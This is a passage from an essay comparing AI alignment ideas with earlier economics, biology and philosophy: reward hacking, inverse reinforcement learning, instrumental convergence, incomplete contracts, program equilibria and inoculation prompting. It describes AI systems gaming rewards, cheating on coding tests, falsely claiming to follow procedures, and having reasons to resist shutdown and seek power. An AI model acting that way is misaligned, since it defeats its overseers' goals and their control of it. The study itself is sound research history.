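### A model of the neglected task

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. For example, a teacher might divide 40 hours a week between test preparation and encouraging curiosity. If the teacher is willing to work those hours for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how they are divided, the school can ask for 20 hours of each. But if the school adds a bonus for test scores, however small, the teacher will spend all 40 hours on test preparation. When pupils need both kinds of teaching, the school may do best to offer no bonus.

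This failure can occur without luck or cheating, even when the test measures exactly what it is meant to measure, because the harm comes from what the test leaves out. The model also explains why so many firms pay fixed wages when they could pay for measured results, which had puzzled economists. According to John and colleagues, later models still imply that the more a measure can distort effort, the less an employer should pay for it.

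Kerr's complaint about universities fits Holmström and Milgrom's model well, since research is easier to measure than teaching. Kerr collected examples of misguided rewards and offered a diagnosis, but Holmström and Milgrom could derive when a reward does more harm than good. Their work is better described as a theory of what Kerr observed than as a second discovery of the same thing.

### Whether reward hacking was a rediscovery

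*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates reward hacking with an office-cleaning robot. A robot that uses a lot of bleach has usually done a lot of cleaning, but if its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, it may pour the bleach down the drain. The paper then names Goodhart's law and cites Goodhart. The general principle behind reward hacking was therefore an old idea that machine learning researchers openly borrowed and renamed.

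Individual cases are more likely to be independent discoveries. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist by rewarding it for moving towards a target, with no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Researchers could discover this problem by watching what their program did, without having read any economics. Later collections contain many more cases of specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated objective but violates the intention behind it. They show that engineers keep running into proxy failure, but not that they repeatedly discover the general law.

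Since 2016 the borrowing has mostly been easy to trace. Manheim and Garrabrant mention that Campbell arguably preceded Goodhart, and list the Lucas critique as closely related. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result to AI systems, treating them as the worker with too many tasks. The paper credits the 1991 article as the foundational result and claims only the application as new. Without that credit, a reader comparing the two theorems might take the later one for a rediscovery after 35 years. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise treats choosing a reward function as closely related to the economist's problem of designing incentives for someone whose work is hard to observe.

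Citing an older idea doesn't guarantee that it fits the case. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) deals with AI assistants that promise to follow a procedure and then don't, such as agreeing to read files one at a time but opening them all in a batch. Nine human raters could not reliably tell from the assistant's text alone whether it had followed the procedure. The paper presents its theorem as a case of regressional failure, in which high scores partly reflect lucky errors. But a reward based only on text doesn't measure how the assistant did the work, so the problem looks much more like Holmström and Milgrom's, in which one task goes unmeasured.

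The table takes as its standard the claim that using a measure to select, reward or control weakens its link to the goal.

| Pair | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and Goodhart | Multiple | Same core claim, different fields, no known contact |
| Goodhart and Lucas | Multiple, on a narrower claim | Both concern regularities that break under policy, but the two men shared a literature |
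| Ridgway and Campbell | Not independent | Both used Blau's study |
| Merton (1940) and Ridgway | Relatives | Merton's officials follow rules and don't chase a score |
| Kerr and Campbell | Relatives | Many of Kerr's rewards never measured the goal |
| Kerr, and Holmström and Milgrom | Relatives | An observation and a theory that explains it |
| Galton's regression and regressional failure | Later relabelling | The same statistics under a new name |
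| Goodhart's law and reward hacking (2016) | Later relabelling | The 2016 paper cites Goodhart |
| Holmström and Milgrom, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* | New application | The later paper credits the earlier result |

### One phenomenon or a family resemblance

John and colleagues think that researchers in all these fields found the same phenomenon. In their account, a regulator with a goal rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. The regulator can be a government, a market or a peahen, and the agents need not be people or even conscious. Pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that there are ways to raise the proxy that do little for the goal.

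Measures don't always fail when they become targets. A company whose internal targets drift too far from making a profit may go bankrupt, and a peacock whose tail grows too large may not survive. Some signals in nature are also hard to fake because they depend directly on health.

The biological examples are the most useful test of the claim because animals don't know Goodhart's law. Females in many species of fish and birds prefer redder males, probably because the red pigments indicate good condition. Some male fish have evolved a different pigment that may require fewer resources, and some male birds have feather structures that make the same amount of pigment look brighter. The males didn't intend to cheat, but these changes have made colour a less reliable guide to their condition.

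Biologists and economists also seem to have found the same remedy separately. In 1973 Michael Spence argued that a qualification can be a reliable signal if it is easier for able people to get, and in 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that a wasteful ornament can be reliable if only fit animals can sustain it. Other biologists still dispute Zahavi's principle, so this may be another case where people agreed on an idea before anyone knew whether it was right.

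John and colleagues list 24 examples in their main table, but five of them, including all four from neuroscience, are their own additions. According to a note to the table, most of the examples without a named law of their own refer to one of the existing laws. The table is therefore good evidence that the idea applies widely, but much weaker evidence that people often reach it independently.

The journal published 20 commentaries by 35 authors along with the article. Peter Nonacs objected that two of the biological examples are not failures. If a peahen's goal is to have sons that attract mates, she should choose a male with a long tail, even if the tail indicates nothing else. John and colleagues replied that there is no single correct goal, and that whether a proxy fails always depends on which goal, regulator and agents the observer picks. That answers Nonacs but makes the unification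 less impressive, because an observer who is free to choose the goal can find proxy failure almost anywhere.

Jakob Kapeller and colleagues, and separately Milind Watve, pointed out that proxies also fail for reasons unrelated to optimization. John and colleagues agreed, and in response introduced their distinction between open and closed failure. The distinction matters in practice because relying more on a measure may help if it is merely incomplete, but usually makes things worse if people are gaming it.

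Other commentators disputed the scope of the account. Tuomas Pernu thought a fully general account should avoid words such as "goal" and "agent". One commentary proposed that rules of thumb, such as the three quick questions doctors use to spot a heart attack, should count as proxies. John and colleagues declined the proposal because they want a proxy to be a single number that something can maximize.

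They read the commentaries as confirming a single phenomenon. Researchers who saw the pattern in their own field were probably keener to write a commentary, so the agreement is weaker evidence than the number of commentaries suggests. They also concede that the formal models in different fields are hard to relate, and that nobody knows what a formal model of the common mechanism would look like. The two numerical examples above illustrate the difficulty. Lucky errors and coaching both make a test less useful, but banning coaching would not reduce lucky errors.

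The reply also has some evidence on poor communication. John and colleagues had suspected that barriers between disciplines were one reason nobody had unified these literatures before. Their own team, with members from neuroscience, economics and ecology, needed more than three years of almost weekly meetings to be confident that they were talking about the same things.

### What alignment researchers added, and what they could have borrowed

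Machine learning researchers can write down both a true reward and a proxy, then watch what a system does with them, whereas economists and managers mostly had to infer a hidden goal from people's behaviour. This has let machine learning researchers make the old warning about targets much more exact.

In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues called a proxy "unhackable" if raising it can never lower the true reward. They proved that, when a system can adopt any policy, this holds only if the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Almost every imperfect proxy can therefore fail in principle. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a similar definition, in which hacking occurs when optimization favours outputs that raise the proxy and degrade the true objective. This definition excludes an employer who hires the top scorer from a thousand applicants and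 gets a very good worker whose score is inflated, because selecting on the score still led to a good hire.

Leo Gao and colleagues measured how fast the damage grows. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human preferences, trained smaller models to imitate it, and then optimized a language model against the imitations. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the true score followed a curve of the form

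R = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The true score rises at first, peaks at *d* = α/2β, and is back where it started at twice that distance. Picking the best answer is pure selection, like hiring on a test score, and yet the formula predicts that too much of it does harm. The proxy's errors must therefore get worse among extreme answers, which is Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal type. Neither Campbell nor Goodhart had any way to say where such a peak would be.

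*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises the common finding of this work, which is that the gap between proxy and goal widens as optimization pressure grows, and that it comes from the proxy rather than the optimizer's intentions. The point about intentions is useful because words such as "gaming" and "corruption" imply that somebody is to blame. But all the research named in that summary dates from 2016 or later, and it would have helped to know about some of the earlier work sooner.

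Holmström and Milgrom's result was probably the most useful. They identified a problem that more accurate measurement of the same quality can't fix, and recommended a weaker incentive. Their recommendation doesn't apply directly to AI training. A school can drop a bonus because teachers will do some teaching for a fixed salary, but a system that learns only from reward learns nothing without it. The nearest equivalent is to stop optimizing early, or to penalise a model for moving far from its starting point.

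Evaluators could also have borrowed methods from people who set exams and performance targets. Manheim collects several, including keeping a metric secret, picking one at random, and choosing it only after the work is done. These methods protect against someone who adapts to a known measure, but they help much less with errors that score well by chance.

Another popular proposal is to use many measures at once, and two of the commentaries on John and colleagues' article recommend it. In their reply, John and colleagues agree that using several measures can slow the failure, but point out that anyone who makes consistent decisions must in effect combine the measures into a single number, which can fail like any other. Ridgway warned managers about combined scores in 1956.

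## Case histories: inferred goals, self-preservation, delegation and programs that read each other

It takes judgement to decide whether Campbell's and Goodhart's laws, each a single sentence, make the same claim. Equations are easier to compare, and economists and machine learning researchers have separately derived the same one for inferring what people want from what they do. Alignment researchers care about this problem because a machine that could solve it might learn people's goals without anyone having to write them down.

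### Inferring goals from behaviour

In the 1980s the economist John Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace an engine. An old engine may fail on the road, but a new one is expensive. Rust wanted to predict how many engines Zurcher would buy at a different price. He couldn't read this directly from the records, because engine prices had hardly changed for years, as O'Briant (2024) explains in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Rust had to infer how much each kind of cost mattered to Zurcher from the decisions Zurcher made.

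In Rust's 1987 method, an analyst guesses the costs, calculates the best replacement policy given those costs, and checks how probable the actual decisions are under that policy. The analyst then adjusts the guess until the decisions are as probable as possible.

The difficulty is that somebody who always follows the best policy will do the same thing every time the same situation comes up, and real people don't. A single odd decision would rule out every guess. Rust therefore assumed that the manager knows things the analyst doesn't, such as that an engine has started to make a strange noise. In the model, each option's value gets a random addition, or shock, which only the manager sees. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability of choosing option *a* is

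P(*a*) = e^(Q(*a*)/σ) / Σ_b e^(Q(*b*)/σ)

Here Q(*a*) is the value of option *a*, including its later consequences, σ is the scale of the shocks, and the sum runs over all the options. The probability of choosing *a* is proportional to exp(Q(*a*)/σ). If σ is 1 and replacing an engine is worth one unit more than keeping it, the manager replaces it 73 per cent of the time, rising to 95 per cent if replacing it is worth three units more. When σ is close to zero the manager nearly always takes the better option, and when σ is very large the two options are almost equally likely.

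Rust's doctoral adviser, Daniel McFadden, had used this rule for one-off choices in 1973. Rust extended it to a series of choices, in which the value of an action today depends on the noisy choices that will follow it:

Q(*s*, *a*) = r(*s*, *a*) + β E[σ log Σ_b e^(Q(*s′*, *b*)/σ)]

Taking action *a* in situation *s* gives an immediate reward r and leads to the next situation, *s′*. The number β is below 1 and discounts future rewards, and E is the average over the possible next situations.

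In 2008 Brian Ziebart and fellow machine learning researchers were trying to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They started from a principle the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, which is to choose the description that fits the data while assuming the least. In practice, this is the description with the highest entropy, a measure of randomness. Their model drivers had to match the real ones on average in certain features of their routes, and otherwise behaved as randomly as possible.

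This also leads to the exponential rule. Suppose that an agent picks option *a* with probability p(*a*) and wants both high value and high entropy, so that it maximizes

Σ p(*a*)Q(*a*) − σ Σ p(*a*) log p(*a*)

Because the probabilities must add up to one, Q(*a*) − σ log p(*a*) must be the same for every option at the maximum, so p(*a*) is proportional to e^(Q(*a*)/σ). The weight on entropy, σ, plays the same role as the scale of Rust's shocks.

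Rust's manager always does what is best and only looks erratic to someone with less information, whereas the agent in the maximum-entropy model randomizes. But Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the same rewards produce the same choice probabilities in both models if the scales match and the shocks average zero, so no record of situations and choices, however long, can show which model is right.

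Ziebart's 2008 model matched Rust's only where each action has only one possible outcome, because it counted the randomness of whole journeys, including randomness from the world rather than the driver. Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this made the model too risk-seeking when outcomes were uncertain. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

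#### Who asked the question first

Other people had asked about hidden goals without using this rule. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked when a given controller is the best possible one for some cost function, a question related to Rust's but about a very different kind of system. Kalman's question reverses the usual problem in control theory, where an engineer starts with the cost function and looks for the best controller. His controllers respond to a situation in exactly one way, so the theory didn't need a rule about noisy choices.

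Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) is much closer to Rust's work. Reinforcement learning starts from a known reward, whereas Ng and Russell wanted to infer an unknown one from an expert's behaviour. They looked for a reward under which that behaviour beats every alternative by as much as possible. In O'Briant's account, they treated noise as a wind that blows the agent off course. With a wind setting of 0.7, the agent takes the best action 70 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. A disastrous action is then just as likely as a slightly worse one, whereas under the exponential rule bad mistakes are rarer than small ones.

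Ng and Russell therefore had the same problem as Rust but a different answer. Russell had already posed the problem in a short 1998 conference paper that cited a 1994 manuscript by Rust and a 1978 article by the economist Thomas Sargent on estimating firms' demand for labour over time. So at least one founder of inverse reinforcement learning knew that economists were working on something similar.

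The case for independence is stronger for Ziebart's formula than for the problem. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, write that Rust's and Ziebart's methods "originated independently" in their two fields. Rawat and Rust also describe the origins as independent. Rust has a personal stake in this history, but if he were defending a priority claim, he would be more likely to suggest that Ziebart borrowed from him. The derivations are better evidence than either statement. Rust derived the formula from hidden shocks and Ziebart derived it from Jaynes's entropy principle. If Ziebart had borrowed the formula, he would have had little reason to replace the argument for it.

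Both fields drew on the mathematics of sequential decisions, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. It shows how to derive the best behaviour from rewards. Anyone who knows it may think of inferring rewards from behaviour instead, so it explains fairly well why both fields took up the same problem, but it does not contain the exponential rule.

The two fields may have reached the same rule because few models of noisy choice give a formula that people can write down and compute quickly. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, for example, the choice probabilities have no simple expression. Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel assumption restrictive but very convenient. The agreement between the fields is therefore weak evidence that people choose this way.

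The fields also ran into the same obstacle, which is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose that a driver collects a bonus on entering each part of town and has to repay it, with interest, on the next move. If the interest exactly offsets the discounting of the future, the bonuses cancel out and the driver's best route stays the same. For any function *h* that assigns a bonus to each situation, the reward

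r(*s*, *a*) + β E[h(*s′*)] − h(*s*)

produces the same behaviour as r(*s*, *a*) does. Economists described this kind of ambiguity in 1993 and 1994, and Ng and colleagues proved their version in 1999.

The ambiguity matters when the world changes. A self-driving car may learn a reward that fits city driving perfectly but partly reflects city traffic, and that reward may make it drive badly in the country. Economists usually deal with this by assuming they know the reward for one action in every situation. A recent machine learning study of readers of serialised fiction did much the same by setting the reward for giving up on a story to zero. This second agreement between the fields is better evidence of a natural framing than the exponential rule is, because the ambiguity is a fact about the problem, not a modelling choice researchers made for convenience.

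#### Who noticed that the models were the same

*Learning Large-Scale Dynamic Discrete Choice Models of Spatio-Temporal Preferences*, a 2015 conference paper on herders in Ethiopia, proves that the economists' models include the maximum-entropy model as a special case. This appears to be the earliest proof connecting the two, and it came 28 years after Rust's article and seven years after Ziebart's.

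Few people seem to know of the 2015 proof. In 2021 Sanghvi and colleagues showed that Rust's and Ziebart's methods are equivalent when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to make explicit connections between the methods. Their account of related work includes a 2017 paper, by three of the same people, that had observed one such connection, but it leaves out the 2015 proof. In 2024 O'Briant wrote that only one other paper had tried to bridge the gap, referring to the 2021 paper. *RL vs IRL; McFadden's Binary Choice*, a set of economics course notes, also credits the 2021 paper with showing that maximum-entropy learning is "a rediscovery" of Rust's method.

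In the same year as O'Briant's paper, Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues derived the exponential rule from Gumbel shocks again. Rawat and Rust describe this as an independent rediscovery of the economists' approach. In December 2025, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* presented the shared rule as background in its introduction.

Poor communication explains why this went on for so long. Ziebart probably rediscovered the exponential rule for sequences of choices years after Rust. But we shouldn't count economics and machine learning as independent discoverers of the idea of inferring rewards from behaviour, because Russell referred to the economics work.

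### Survival and resources as means to other goals

An AI system that correctly infers a harmless goal might still behave dangerously in pursuit of it. Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. Even though the robot has no fear of death, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". By similar reasoning, an AI system has a reason to acquire money, computing power and almost anything else useful for many purposes. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same means, or instruments.

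Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who gave their names to the method for estimating unseen ideas, were forerunners. Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon surpass people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Neither argued that survival or resources would help a machine achieve nearly any goal. They don't count as independent of each other, because they had worked together on codebreaking during the war.

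Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came much closer. In their textbook, Russell and Peter Norvig credit him with suggesting that a program designed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. His suggestion contains the main idea about resources, but Russell and Norvig don't date it, so we can't say who had the idea first or who might have heard Minsky's remark.

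Steve Omohundro generalized the argument in 2008, in *The Basic AI Drives*. He wrote that, without special precautions, even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources. Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name and form in 2012, but he credited Omohundro's papers, so his work is not an independent rediscovery.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, quotes Bostrom's thesis and states part of it mathematically. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. One can measure the power of a situation by drawing many goals at random, working out how well the best possible agent would do at each from there, and averaging the results.

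A small example shows why such an agent would often avoid being switched off. Suppose that switching off leads to one final outcome and staying on leaves three others available. A goal assigns a value to each of the four outcomes, with the values drawn independently from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the better choice for three quarters of goals, although none of them assigns value to survival itself. If staying on leaves 99 outcomes available, the share rises to 99 per cent.

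The example treats all goals as equally likely, but developers don't choose goals at random, and a system that they have trained to accept being switched off may have one of the unusual goals that favour it. The result also depends on which outcomes count as different. If the system's training doesn't distinguish between the 99 outcomes, they should count as one, and half of all goals would favour switching off. Finally, a system could prefer to stay on without planning to seize power. A robot sent to fetch coffee needs to survive only until it has fetched it, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out, and broader goals would give a system more lasting reasons to survive.

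Later theorems drop some of the assumptions, with one covering agents that don't behave optimally and another covering agents that learn goals in training. Philosophers still disagree about how much the arguments and theorems establish. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems support a thesis strong enough to show that power-seeking AI is a serious threat to humanity's survival. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic and defends what it calls an important kernel of truth in the idea, but concludes that the idea is more likely to predict what AI systems do if they have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

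#### The same idea without AI

If instrumental convergence is a natural framing, people who had no interest in AI should have noticed it too. The philosopher John Rawls came close to Bostrom's observation about means 41 years earlier, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls needed a way to compare how well off people are when they want different things from life, so he proposed a list of "primary goods" that a rational person would want whatever else they wanted. These include rights, opportunities, income and wealth.

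Rawls asked how a just society should distribute primary goods among people who accept fair terms of cooperation, whereas Omohundro predicted that a machine would take them. Rawls's list also includes self-respect, which has no obvious equivalent for a chess robot. He later redefined primary goods as what free and equal citizens need, which moved them further from the idea of a means to any end.

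In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, who studied artificial life, introduced a measure called empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that an agent can send, through its actions, to its own later sensors. In a world without chance, that is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable situations the agent can bring about:

empowerment = log₂(number of situations it can reach)

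A robot that can reach eight different situations has an empowerment of 3 bits. A switched-off robot can only stay where it is, so its empowerment is zero.

Empowerment resembles Turner's definition of power, and both measures fall when an agent loses options. But empowerment measures what an agent can bring about, whether or not any goal would favour it. Klyubin and colleagues also proposed building it into agents as a substitute for a goal, one that could keep them active and adaptable. Omohundro's concern is that the drive appears even when nobody builds it in.

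Turner and colleagues also mention turnpike theory, a related idea from economics. It shows that the best plans for building up an economy often follow much the same path for most of the way even if their final targets differ, like drivers with different destinations using the same motorway.

These resemblances are good evidence that people from different backgrounds can easily see that some means serve many ends. But because the argument takes only a step or two, agreement on it is weak evidence for the stronger claims that later writers based on it. None of the similar ideas supports the prediction that AI systems will seek power. Most later work that makes this prediction builds openly on Omohundro and Bostrom.

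### Delegation under incomplete instructions

People have always had to delegate work without being able to say exactly what they want. Suppose a shopkeeper pays a mover for each box carried across a room, and there is a vase in the way. Their agreement doesn't mention vases, but the mover will walk around the vase, knowing that the shopkeeper would object to breaking it and that a court might agree. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over.

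The shopkeeper can't solve this with a longer agreement. Even if only 20 yes-or-no circumstances could affect the job (is there a vase, is the floor wet, is a child in the room), they would combine in 2²⁰ ways, or more than a million cases. Economists and lawyers call an agreement that leaves some cases open an incomplete contract.

In 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart based a theory of ownership on this problem. They reasoned that since no contract covers everything, it matters who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out, and that this right normally belongs to the owner of the asset involved. If a power station buys all its coal from the mine next door, for instance, the contract won't cover every possible dispute. Each side may then hesitate to invest in equipment that is useful only for dealing with the other, in case the other takes advantage of it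 later. Who should own the mine depends partly on whose investment matters more.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, brought the literature on incomplete contracts to alignment researchers. It treats a reward function as a contract between designer and machine, and argues that designers will unintentionally and unavoidably leave gaps in it. The paper acknowledges that the theory comes from economics and law, where scholars have long studied the human counterpart of the alignment problem, though the problem may be fairly new to computer scientists.

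Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper is not a rediscovery, even though it came 32 years after Grossman and Hart's article and the two fields had little in common. They deliberately reviewed the older work, looked for parallels and pointed out technical results that alignment researchers might use. No comparable documented link connects Ziebart with Rust.

The theory was borrowed more than the problem was. AI researchers had already noticed on their own that designers leave things out of reward functions, since a robot that breaks vases makes this obvious. Several people may therefore have discovered independently that instructions are incomplete, as with the simulated cyclist that rode in circles, but the analysis of what to do about it does not have several independent discoverers.

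Openly borrowing an idea from another field also makes it easier to see where the comparison fails. A human contract works despite its gaps because people fill them using custom, law and common sense. Machines don't automatically have this background, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on how to build AI that can connect an incomplete instruction with the norms around it. Grossman and Hart's answer, to give the right party the power to decide whatever the contract doesn't cover, helps less directly with a machine that can't tell when its instructions don't cover a case.

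Seven years later, *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applied the idea to language models. A complete contract with a model would have to define the right action and reward for every possible input-output pair, which is infeasible for a system that answers questions on any subject. The paper cites the 2018 work and adds that the implications for language models "remain underexplored".

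### Programs that read each other

Other people or machines can read a machine's instructions exactly, which is a useful difference from instructions to a person. This changes the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of how two sensible people can end up worse off than necessary.

Each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will choose. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each. If both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, a player gets one more point by defecting, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

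Suppose each player submits a program to play the game, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. The simplest program that makes cooperation safe cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

If both players submit this program, each copy detects that the other is identical, so both cooperate and each player gets 2 points. If one player switches to any other program, its code will be different, so the original program will defect against it. The player who switched then gets 1 point by defecting or nothing by cooperating. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The programs cooperate even though the players meet only once and can't make binding promises.

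Logicians had shown decades earlier how to write a program that reconstructs its own text. Such a program can compare its code with another program's without storing a full copy of itself, which would need to contain another copy, and so on.

#### Three appearances of one program

The economist R. Preston McAfee described this program in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988, and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) write that Tennenholtz "reproduced this result" and call the three versions functionally equivalent. The economist Ariel Rubinstein also discussed the idea in a 1998 book on models of limited rationality. These people almost certainly had the same program, because its one rule leaves hardly any room for variation.

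It is harder to establish whether McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz found the program independently. The word "reproduced" leaves open whether Tennenholtz knew of the earlier versions. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists a journal for Howard's paper but none for McAfee's, which would have been easy to miss if it never appeared in one. Judging by their work, the three also used the program for different purposes. McAfee was interested in what economic decision-makers can compute, Howard in whether rational players can cooperate in a single game, and Tennenholtz in a general theory of games between programs.

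They also had some of the same earlier ideas to draw on. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players who know that they reason alike should cooperate, since they will reach the same decision. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality", and his 1979 bestseller *Gödel, Escher, Bach* introduced many readers to programs that reproduce their own text. A reader who combined the two ideas would have most of the idea behind McAfee's program.

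In the 1980s the economist Ken Binmore also imagined players as programs that exchange their code before a game, but he still rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational. This suggests that the setting alone does not make the answer obvious. Someone who does want safe cooperation, however, has few simpler options than cooperating only with an exact copy, and this small set of options probably explains much of why people kept rediscovering the idea.

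Tennenholtz mainly contributed a name and a general theory. In a program equilibrium, neither player can gain by submitting a different program, given the other's. Other researchers then worked out which outcomes these equilibria can support in a wide range of games. Barasz and colleagues call the simple program CliqueBot, while *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) calls it IsMeBot, so a search for one name may miss work that uses the other.

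#### Proof in place of matching

The simple program's weakness is that it defects against any program that differs from it at all. If somebody adds a comment to one copy, which has no effect on what the program does, the two copies defect against each other. Simulating the other program is an obvious improvement, but if the other program also simulates its opponent, each has to wait for the other to finish, and neither ever makes a move.

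Barasz and colleagues instead studied FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove mathematically that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its logic never proves anything false, no opponent can exploit it. It's less clear what happens when two FairBots meet. Each will cooperate only if the other does, so it might seem that both could defect.

In fact they always cooperate, provided that they can search through enough proofs. The argument has four steps.

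1. Call the two programs Ann and Bob. If there is a proof that Bob cooperates, Ann finds it and cooperates.
2. Likewise, if there is a proof that Ann cooperates, Bob finds it and cooperates.
3. A proof that *both* cooperate contains a proof about each of them. So if such a proof exists, both really do cooperate, and the programs' logic is strong enough to establish this.
4. Löb's theorem, a result from mathematical logic, says that if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. There is therefore a proof that both cooperate, and Ann and Bob find it.

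Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues reproduce the proof with permission. Because the argument depends on what the programs do and not on how their code looks, two FairBots can cooperate even if written in different languages.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could get 3 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

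FairBot and the program that McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz described both read the opponent's code, but they belong to different idea families. The earlier program relies on matching text, so an added comment defeats it, while FairBot relies on proof and is unaffected. Barasz and colleagues also cite all three predecessors, so their work extends the earlier idea rather than rediscovering it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) is also an extension, which derives the FairBot result again in an appendix but keeps the name.

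The table gives the gap between the earlier work and the later work. "None known" means no citation or contact has been found, which is weaker than evidence that there was none.

| Case | Gap in years | Communities | Known links | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman (1964) and Rust (1987), inferred goals | 23 | Control engineering; economics | None known | Relatives: Kalman had no rule for noisy choices |
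| Rust and Ng and Russell (2000), inferred goals | 13 | Economics; machine learning | Russell cited Rust in 1998 | Same problem, different method, not fully independent |
| Rust and Ziebart (2008, corrected in 2010), exponential rule | 21 to 23 | Economics; machine learning | Bellman's mathematics; Russell's references | Probably a delayed rediscovery |
| Minsky (undated) and Omohundro (2008), resources as a means | Unknown | AI research | None known | Same core idea, independence unknown |
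| Rawls (1971) and Omohundro, useful means | 37 | Political philosophy; AI research | None known | Relatives: Rawls wanted to share the goods fairly |
| Klyubin and colleagues (2005) and Omohundro, keeping options open | 3 | Artificial life; AI research | None known | Relatives: a drive to build in, not one to expect |
| Omohundro, Bostrom (2012) and *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) | 4, then 7 | AI research and philosophy | Later works cite earlier ones | Development of one idea |
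| Grossman and Hart (1986) and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) | 32 | Economics; alignment | Open review of the older literature | Borrowing |
| McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988), matching code | 4 | Economics; decision theory | None known | Same program, probably a multiple |
| McAfee and Tennenholtz (2004), matching code | 20 | Economics; computer science | None known | Same program, possibly a delayed rediscovery |
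| Tennenholtz and Barasz and colleagues (2014) | 10 | Computer science; alignment | The later paper cites the earlier | New idea that builds on the old one |

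## Case histories: alignment methods found by several groups at nearly the same time

Machine learning researchers derived Rust's rule for noisy choices about two decades after Rust did. Language model researchers have sometimes reached the same method within weeks of each other. Groups that publish that close together are unlikely to have copied each other's published papers, but one may have heard about the other's work from a colleague, or both may have started from the same recent result. The best-documented case is inoculation prompting, which two groups published together in October 2025.

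### What the inoculation groups found

Inoculation prompting means asking for an unwanted behaviour during training and leaving the request out afterwards. A model that already cheats when asked learns little from examples of requested cheating, so training on them is less likely to make it cheat all the time.

Wichers and colleagues tried this in four settings. In the coding setting, with two of their four requests, a small model solved more exercises correctly after training than before, even though every solution in its training data was a cheat. They also trained a model to score restaurant reviews, on data in which reviews that mentioned the ambiance always got high marks. When the training prompt stated this false pattern, the model relied on it much less afterwards. In a third setting, the model learned to agree with users about arithmetic, because the users in the data were always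 right. The request "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the model less likely to accept wrong answers later, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. The fourth setting used persuasive but abusive replies to Reddit posts, and most of the requests for abuse made the trained model less abusive.

If the explanation is right, the requests that best bring out a behaviour before training should also best prevent it. In four tests, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 between the two effects. In a fifth, none of the requests made the untrained model cheat, yet some still worked, according to Anthropic's summary of the work.

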